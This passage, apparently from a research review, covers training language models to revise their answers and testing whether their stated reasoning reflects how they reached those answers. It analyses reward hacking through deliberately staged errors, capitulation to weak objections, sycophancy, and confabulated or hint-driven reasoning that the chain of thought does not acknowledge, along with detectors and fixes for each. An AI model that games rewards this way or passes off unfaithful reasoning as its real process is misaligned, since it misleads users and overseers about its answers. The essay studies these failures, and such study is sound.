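Most of the rest came from a test with only 272 questions. On the two largest tests, the correction stage added about 0.2 and 0.4 points on average. It also gave the models more training on the correct steps, which could have improved their reasoning without improving their ability to spot errors.

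Another concern is that every example in the correction stage contains a wrong step, so the stage doesn't teach the model to leave right steps alone. SCoRe found that a similar imbalance led a model to change more right answers to wrong ones.

### Turning revisions into better first answers

Some methods use revision mainly to train the model to give better first answers. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) begins by having a model attempt problems, telling it whether each attempt was right, and then having it revise the attempts. The researchers keep about 6,000 examples in which the revised answer is right and train the model on them.

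In the second phase, one copy of the model answers a new question without help. Another copy receives the whole answer and whether it was right, then predicts each token again. Training brings the first copy's probabilities closer to the second's. If the answer went wrong at a particular line, the second copy can give the wrong tokens there a lower probability, which gives the first copy much more information than a single score for the whole answer.

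The table shows average accuracy on eight sets of maths and coding problems, with similar amounts of computation for each training method.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 53.1% | 44.8% |
| Imitating its own right answers | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Revision examples | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| Revision examples, then second phase | 60.3% | 51.5% |

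After the first phase, the models wrote very long replies full of revisions. The second phase roughly halved their length and still improved accuracy.

The model did learn to revise better. On competition problems, a second attempt raised the original Qwen model's accuracy by 1.1 points and the revision-trained model's by 5.0. But the researchers told the models whether the first attempt was right, which ordinary users can't do. The results in the table come from a single reply to each problem, so they measure how well the model answers without that help.

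Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ScRPO*, also return to a model's wrong answers, which they collect during ordinary reinforcement learning. Every five rounds, they tell the model that these answers were wrong and ask it to analyse the error and try again. If the new answer is right, training reinforces only the analysis. The wrong answers received no reward when the model first wrote them, so it can't gain reward by making more mistakes.

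The share of these mistakes that a 7-billion-parameter model could fix rose from 15% to a peak of 32%. Its average accuracy on five ordinary maths tests was 77.8%, compared with 76.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 74.6% with no further training. Because the model is always told that its answer was wrong, this training can teach it to diagnose an error but not to notice one.

### Length penalties pull the other way

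Developers can discourage unnecessary text by subtracting a small amount from the reward for every token, but this can cancel out a reward for revision. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.005 points per 1,000 tokens. Kang and colleagues found that reflection raised DeepSeek-R1-0528's accuracy on MATH500 by 3.2 percentage points and used about 2,200 tokens, so the model would gain 0.032 points and lose 0.011. On AIME 2024, reflection raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and used 3,450 tokens, so the model would gain 0.004 points and lose 0.017. The model would therefore get the most reward by continuing to reflect on MATH500 but not on AIME 2024.

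A length penalty doesn't distinguish repeated checking, which it would be sensible to cut, from the reasoning that leads to the answer, so a model may learn to cut both. Zavidnyi and colleagues concluded that their token limit had compressed that reasoning.

A length penalty can also strengthen the incentive to make deliberate errors. Suppose a full solution incurs a penalty of $c$, and training credits the first attempt with the total reward from both attempts. Two full, correct attempts earn $2 - 2c$. A placeholder such as "0", which incurs almost no penalty, followed by a correct solution earns $1 + \alpha - c$. The placeholder strategy earns more whenever $\alpha > 1 - c$, so a bonus that was safe without the penalty may be unsafe with it.

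Han and colleagues penalize needless revisions, which is more precise than penalizing length because it doesn't penalize the work before the first answer. Their method cut the length of replies to MATH500 problems by nearly half compared with common training methods, without counting tokens. However, the developer must know the right answer during training, whereas a length penalty works on any question.

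### Capitulation and staged doubt

Rewarding a model for changing its answer, whether or not the change was right, would teach it to give in. None of the methods described here do this, since they all check the answers. But a model can also learn to give in if, during training, it is asked to look again only after it has made a mistake, because the request then becomes evidence of a mistake.

Even a well-designed reward for revision may not protect a model when its answers are challenged. Abbasloo and Cheng confronted Qwen3-8B with its own objections and counted how often it gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The original model did so on 10.3% of all questions and the SCoRe version on 12.2%. A version trained to review its answers without an opponent did so on 15.0%, although its training penalised abandoning right answers. Self-disagreement reduced the rate to 1.0%.

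Even without a faulty reward, a model can also learn to make a mistake or express uncertainty only so that it can resolve it. In the first phase of He and colleagues' method, the model learns to write some examples in full, including a wrong attempt, the words "Wait, this response is not correct", and the right solution, so it practises the error as well as the correction. Han and colleagues avoid this by letting the model read the wrong attempt without training it to write one. When they removed this safeguard, accuracy fell on every test.

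Staged doubt would be harder to prevent on questions with no checkable answer, where developers may rely on people or other models to score replies. De Neys and Raoelison found that people and models both tend to prefer an answer that follows long reflection, even when the answer is no more accurate. A model could earn higher scores from these judges by adding a mistake and then convincingly correcting it.

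When answers can be checked, developers can look for deliberate errors by comparing a model's first answers with those of a model trained only for accuracy. In Abbasloo and Cheng's experiments, first answers were about as accurate with self-disagreement as with accuracy training. Qwen's were right 55.6% of the time with self-disagreement and 54.1% with accuracy training, and Gemma's 36.9% and 37.0%. With SCoRe, Qwen's first answers were similarly accurate, at 55.3%, but Gemma's were right only 32.9% of the time. The Gemma result varied widely between training runs, and SCoRe rewards first answers only in its second stage, so the lower score may reflect less practice rather than deliberate errors.

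## Telling reconsideration from justification

A model that changes its answer from 10 to 12 may have found a mistake, given in to an objection, or written 10 only to correct it later. A model that starts with 12 and keeps it may have checked the answer or merely defended it. The text can look the same in every case, so to tell them apart, researchers have to find out what the model would have done if the reasons had been different.

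### Three conditions and their tests

Genuine reconsideration has three requirements:

- The answer could have changed.
- Good reasons change it more often than bad ones.
- The stated reasons are the ones that changed it or kept it in place.

Someone who adds up a bill again and gets the same total has reconsidered it, provided they would have changed the total if they had found an error. So a model can reconsider an answer without changing it. A changed answer also doesn't prove that the model reconsidered, because a model can change its answer just to please someone.

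It takes many conversations to show whether a model meets these conditions. To check that its answers can change, researchers ask the model to reconsider a large set of them. They then compare the share of wrong answers it corrects with the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones.

To check that the model gives good reasons more weight than bad ones, they vary the quality of an objection but keep its tone the same. One user might write "I'm fairly sure that's wrong, because you divided by 4 instead of 5", and another "I'm fairly sure that's wrong, because totals like this are usually even". If the better objection also sounded more confident, a model that responds only to confidence would seem to respond to arguments.

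To check the stated reasons, researchers alter or remove steps of the written reasoning and see whether the answer follows.

### Two models that change equally often

The counts in this example are invented. Two models answer yes-or-no questions, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right. Each model receives 300 objections in the same tone. Each of 100 wrong answers gets a sound objection in one conversation and an irrelevant one in another. Each of 100 right answers gets an irrelevant objection.

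| Answer and objection | Changed by the responsive model | Changed by the compliant model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, sound reason | 80 | 35 |
| Wrong answer, irrelevant reason | 20 | 35 |
| Right answer, irrelevant reason | 5 | 35 |
| Total | 105 | 105 |

Both models change 35% of their answers. The compliant model changes them at that rate whatever the objection and whether or not the answer is right. It corrects 70 answers and spoils 35 only because two-thirds of the objections concerned wrong answers, so those totals don't show that it benefits from thinking again.

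A better measure is $g - b$, where $g$ is the share of wrong answers that change after a sound reason and $b$ is the share of the same answers that change after an irrelevant one. The difference is 60 percentage points for the responsive model and zero for the compliant one. The responsive model also changes more wrong answers than right ones after an irrelevant reason, which suggests that it sometimes finds the mistake on its own when it reconsiders.

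The difference matters most when first answers are usually right. If 90% are right and users send only irrelevant objections, the responsive model's accuracy falls to 87.5% and the compliant model's to 62%.

Abbasloo and Cheng's results on self-disagreement allow a rough comparison of this kind. Before training, Gemma 2 9B accepted right objections 18 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and afterwards 45 points more often. Qwen3-8B became much more likely to reject objections, but only a little better at distinguishing right ones from wrong ones, with the gap growing from 37 to 42 points. However, the right and wrong objections concerned different answers, so these gaps also reflect how confident the models were in their initial answers.

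### Altering a step

Suppose 24 children split into groups of four, and each group needs three pens. A model writes that there are six groups, so the class needs 18 pens. A researcher changes "six" to "seven", deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the model answers 21, its answer depends on that step. If it still answers 18, it may have ignored the step or corrected the mistake. A correction is a sign of careful reasoning, but a step the model ignored had no effect on the answer, so the researcher has to read the continuation as well as score the answer.

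Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran this kind of test and found that answers depend more on the written steps when a task is harder for the model. They point out that models in real use often receive wrong steps they didn't write, for example in a tool's output or a web page. In that situation, following the wrong step is a weakness.

### Steps written after the answer has settled

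*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) compared the text with the activations one step at a time, using seven sets of reasoning questions and nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

After each step, they converted the activations into probabilities for possible tokens. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 30%, and they checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. A step is *aligned* if the model has both committed to the answer and stated it, or has done neither. If a model commits at the third of ten steps and states its answer at the eighth, steps three to seven are not aligned and the alignment is 50%.

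The average was 61.9%, and results varied more between sets of questions than between models. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, reached 90% on a broad set of multiple-choice questions and 4% on a set of planning puzzles.

The researchers sorted about 168,000 mismatches into overlapping types. In 58% of them, the probability had stopped changing but the model kept writing as if it were still working out the answer. They call these *confabulated steps*. Such steps needn't contain anything false, unlike the invented premises that Cox and colleagues found under steering.

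Replacing the text of these steps with other text changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. This is good evidence that the answer didn't depend on the content of these steps. Cutting the chain at one of them left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step, but this is weaker evidence, because steps written after the answer has settled tend to come late, when more of the useful reasoning is already in place.

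Li and colleagues also report that the committed answer never changed during such a step in the 314 cases they examined. But they chose these steps because the probability hardly moved, so this result is almost true by definition. It doesn't show that the answer couldn't have changed. To test that, researchers could plant an error just before such a step and see whether the model catches it.

The measure tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has firmly settled on a wrong one counts as uncommitted. 30% is also a low threshold for commitment, though thresholds from 10% to 50% gave similar results.

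Training can change the type of mismatch. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, 37% of mismatches were confabulated steps and 29% were strong contradictions between the activations and the text. In an ordinary model of the same design, the figures were 58% and 7%. Someone who had learned to spot idle text in one model could therefore miss the main problem in the other.

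### Small models that use their whole chain

Sullivan and Koller (2026) got a different result in a check from October 2026. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, they were studying why the language of reasoning chains becomes strange during training, and they needed to check whether their models were using the chains. They had trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems, some by imitation and some by reinforcement learning.

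Researchers gave each model growing portions of its own chain of thought and measured the probability of its final answer. For nearly all the models, the probability kept rising toward the end of the chain, so they hadn't settled early. The exception was a group of Gemma models trained by imitation, which the researchers had selected to match the accuracy of the versions trained by reinforcement learning.

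Sullivan and Koller then replaced each chain with one of similar length from a different question. The probability of the original answer fell by 84 to 92 percentage points in the Qwen models, but by as little as 5 in one of the Gemma models. This test provides weaker evidence than the one with partial chains, because a chain about another problem leads to a different number and may shift the model's answer towards it, as misleading reasoning did in Cox and colleagues' experiments.

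The two studies are compatible if difficulty determines how much a model uses its chain of thought, as Jia and Mu's results suggest. School maths is easy for most current models, but the Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning solved only 12% of the problems.

### Early settling as a sign of a hint

A model that has seen the answer in its instructions doesn't need to work it out, but it may still write a plausible solution. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this from how early the answer settles. They gave a small model (3 billion parameters) 50 school maths problems, once normally and once with the correct answer added as a hint.

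After every 30 tokens of reasoning, they forced five answers. If $c(t)$ is the share that match the model's own final answer after $t$ of the chain's $T$ tokens, the *self-commitment latency* is

$$\tau = \min\{\,t/T : c(t) \ge 0.8\,\}$$

The method measures how much of the chain the model has to write before at least four of the five forced answers match. Because it compares the model with itself, it works even when nobody knows the right answer, whereas an earlier method, TRACE, needs a program that can score the forced answers.

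The median latency was 0.727 without the hint and 0.032 with it, and latency was longer without the hint for 43 of the 50 problems. Classifying the two conditions by latency gave an AUC of 0.878. The AUC rose to 0.931 among the 40 problems the model solved both times, so the method wasn't just detecting wrong answers.

Shen and colleagues first expected honest reasoning to show more backtracking, where the model's commitment to its final answer falls. Measuring backtracking gave an AUC of 0.520, hardly better than guessing.

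A short latency shows that an answer was available early, but not where it came from. The hint stayed in the instructions during forced answering, so the model could copy it. A model without a hint can also settle on an answer immediately because the problem is easy, as the researchers observed. The method therefore needs a comparison with similar problems known to be free of hints.

Even then, most alarms could be false. At its best threshold, the method classified 89% of the chains correctly. If it is equally accurate on chains that rely on a hint and chains that don't, and one chain in 20 relies on a hint, only about 30% of the chains it flags would actually rely on one. The flags are useful for choosing which chains to inspect, but they aren't enough to accuse a model of cheating.

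### Training answers to depend on reasoning

Developers could instead train models so that the answer does depend on the chain. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure dependence by cutting the chain at each token. If $p_k$ is the probability of the final answer after $k$ tokens and $p_T$ is its probability after the whole chain, then

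$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} D(p_k, p_T)$$

where CIR stands for *causal importance of reasoning* and $D$ is a measure of difference that is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means that the answer was about as likely before the reasoning as after it.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks, with rewards based only on the answers. The score fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Where the final reasoning was both unimportant and hard for another model to follow, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. Settling early didn't hurt performance on those tasks, but it misled anyone who read the chain as an explanation.

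An answer can also depend on reasoning that nobody can check. A chain consisting only of "apply the usual trick, then simplify" might strongly affect the answer without showing a reader how to reach it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues therefore measure separately whether another model can get an answer from the chain alone.

They found two ways to raise both scores. The first was to have the model imitate 64 reasoning chains from a stronger model before the usual reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where the scores had been near zero, CIR ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples, and accuracy rose too. The second was to add CIR to the reward, which left accuracy about the same.

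In *CRoS* (2026), Yu, Chen and colleagues had less success with that reward. They trained Gemma 3 4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. With CIR in the reward, its average chain shrank from 1,890 tokens to 316, and only 30% of the chains worked through to the final answer. Cutting a chain changes the answer more if the remaining part contains little information, so a model can raise its score by leaving out useful steps. The two teams used different models and tasks, so the reward may not always have this effect.

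Another training method inserts errors into the chain of thought and rewards the model if its answer changes. This penalises a model that detects the error and keeps the right answer. After this training, 12% of chains contained words such as "wait" or "actually", compared with 18% after ordinary training.

Yu, Chen and colleagues propose shuffling the steps instead, which leaves every line intact. If $\ell(s)$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after the chain $s$, and $\tilde{s}_1, \dots, \tilde{s}_M$ are shuffled versions, the score is

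$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\tilde{s}_j)$$

If the log-probability is −0.1 in the original order and averages −0.6 after shuffling, the score is 0.5. The researchers reward a high score only when the final answer is right.

| Training reward | Accuracy on new puzzles | Hints acknowledged | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.0% | 20.2% | 0.106 |
| Right answers only | 41.8% | 18.8% | 0.139 |
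| Plus dependence, cutting the chain (CIR) | 34.2% | 10.7% | 0.191 |
| Plus dependence, inserting errors | 43.0% | 16.1% | 0.159 |
| Plus dependence, shuffling steps | 46.8% | 34.0% | 0.218 |

The third column directly tests whether the stated reasons are the real ones. The researchers added hints, such as a note that a Stanford professor had given a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned its influence. Shuffling produced the highest rate of mentions by far, but the chain of thought still didn't mention the hint in two-thirds of these cases.

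Shuffling can also miss reasoning whose steps all matter but work in any order, such as an argument that rules out three suspects one by one. The reward therefore favours chains in which each line builds on the last, which suits calculation better than weighing separate pieces of evidence.

### Why dependence is not enough

The model that depended most on the order of its reasoning was also the most sycophantic. On one test, it also declined only 64.9% of the questions that have no answer, compared with 70.2% for the original model. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its chain of reasoning is more easily influenced by whatever the chain contains, including a user's hint or an answer it should not have attempted.

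The model trained with shuffling acknowledged a larger share of the hints it followed than the original model did, but it also followed hints more often, so its total number of unacknowledged hint-driven answers may have risen. If the sycophancy score is the share of answers that a hint changed, the original model followed a hint without acknowledging it on about 8% of questions (0.106 × 79.8%), and the model trained with shuffling did so on about 14%.

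A model that accepts every argument will change its answer when someone inserts a false step, so it will get full marks on a test that only counts changes. The compliant model in the invented example would also do well. Such a test measures dependence on arguments, which combines the effects of good and bad reasons, whereas reconsideration requires the model to respond to them differently. Training for reconsideration would have to reward the model both for following a sound step and for rejecting an unsound one. Self-disagreement does something similar for whole objections, but it requires the developers to know the right answer.

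### What developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, and is central to Claude's training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be open about its confidence and reasoning. Claude may explore ideas before it answers, but that reasoning should lead into the final response and reflect what really drives its behaviour. This is close to the requirement that the stated reasons be the real ones.

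OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the Spec's five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A false account of how the model reached an answer would seem to violate this value, since it misdescribes something the model did.

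Both aims are hard to meet because a model may not know how it reached its answer. For example, Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong but not necessarily a lie. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One difficult case is an explanation that is sound but doesn't describe how the model found the answer.

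### Is a labelled justification honest?

An explanation can give a reason to believe an answer or describe how someone reached it. "The answer is 408 because 17 × 24 is 340 plus 68" gives a reason, while "I got 408 by adding 340 and 68" describes a process. A person who remembered the product could truthfully say only the first sentence, and that would not be deceptive. Mathematicians often believe a theorem long before they can prove it, and the delay doesn't make the proof any weaker.

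A model can honestly justify an immediate answer, provided it doesn't present the explanation as a record of how it reached the answer. It could write, "My immediate answer was 408. Here is a calculation that confirms it." The calculation is also a real check if it would have exposed a wrong answer.

A label helps less when the reader can't check the reasons. Suppose a model immediately recommends one of two job candidates and then lists three of that candidate's strengths. Every item may be true and the label accurate, but the reader can't tell whether the model looked for weaknesses or would have found three equally good strengths in the other candidate. People also tend to trust answers that seem to follow long thought, so a label may not offset a long, confident argument. The model should say whether it looked for reasons against its choice, and what it found.

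The label also has to be true, and a model's own account of when it settled on an answer is not reliable evidence. Developers could check the label by making the model answer at a few points in its chain of thought. If the model already gave its final answer before the reasoning began, a program could add a note about that.
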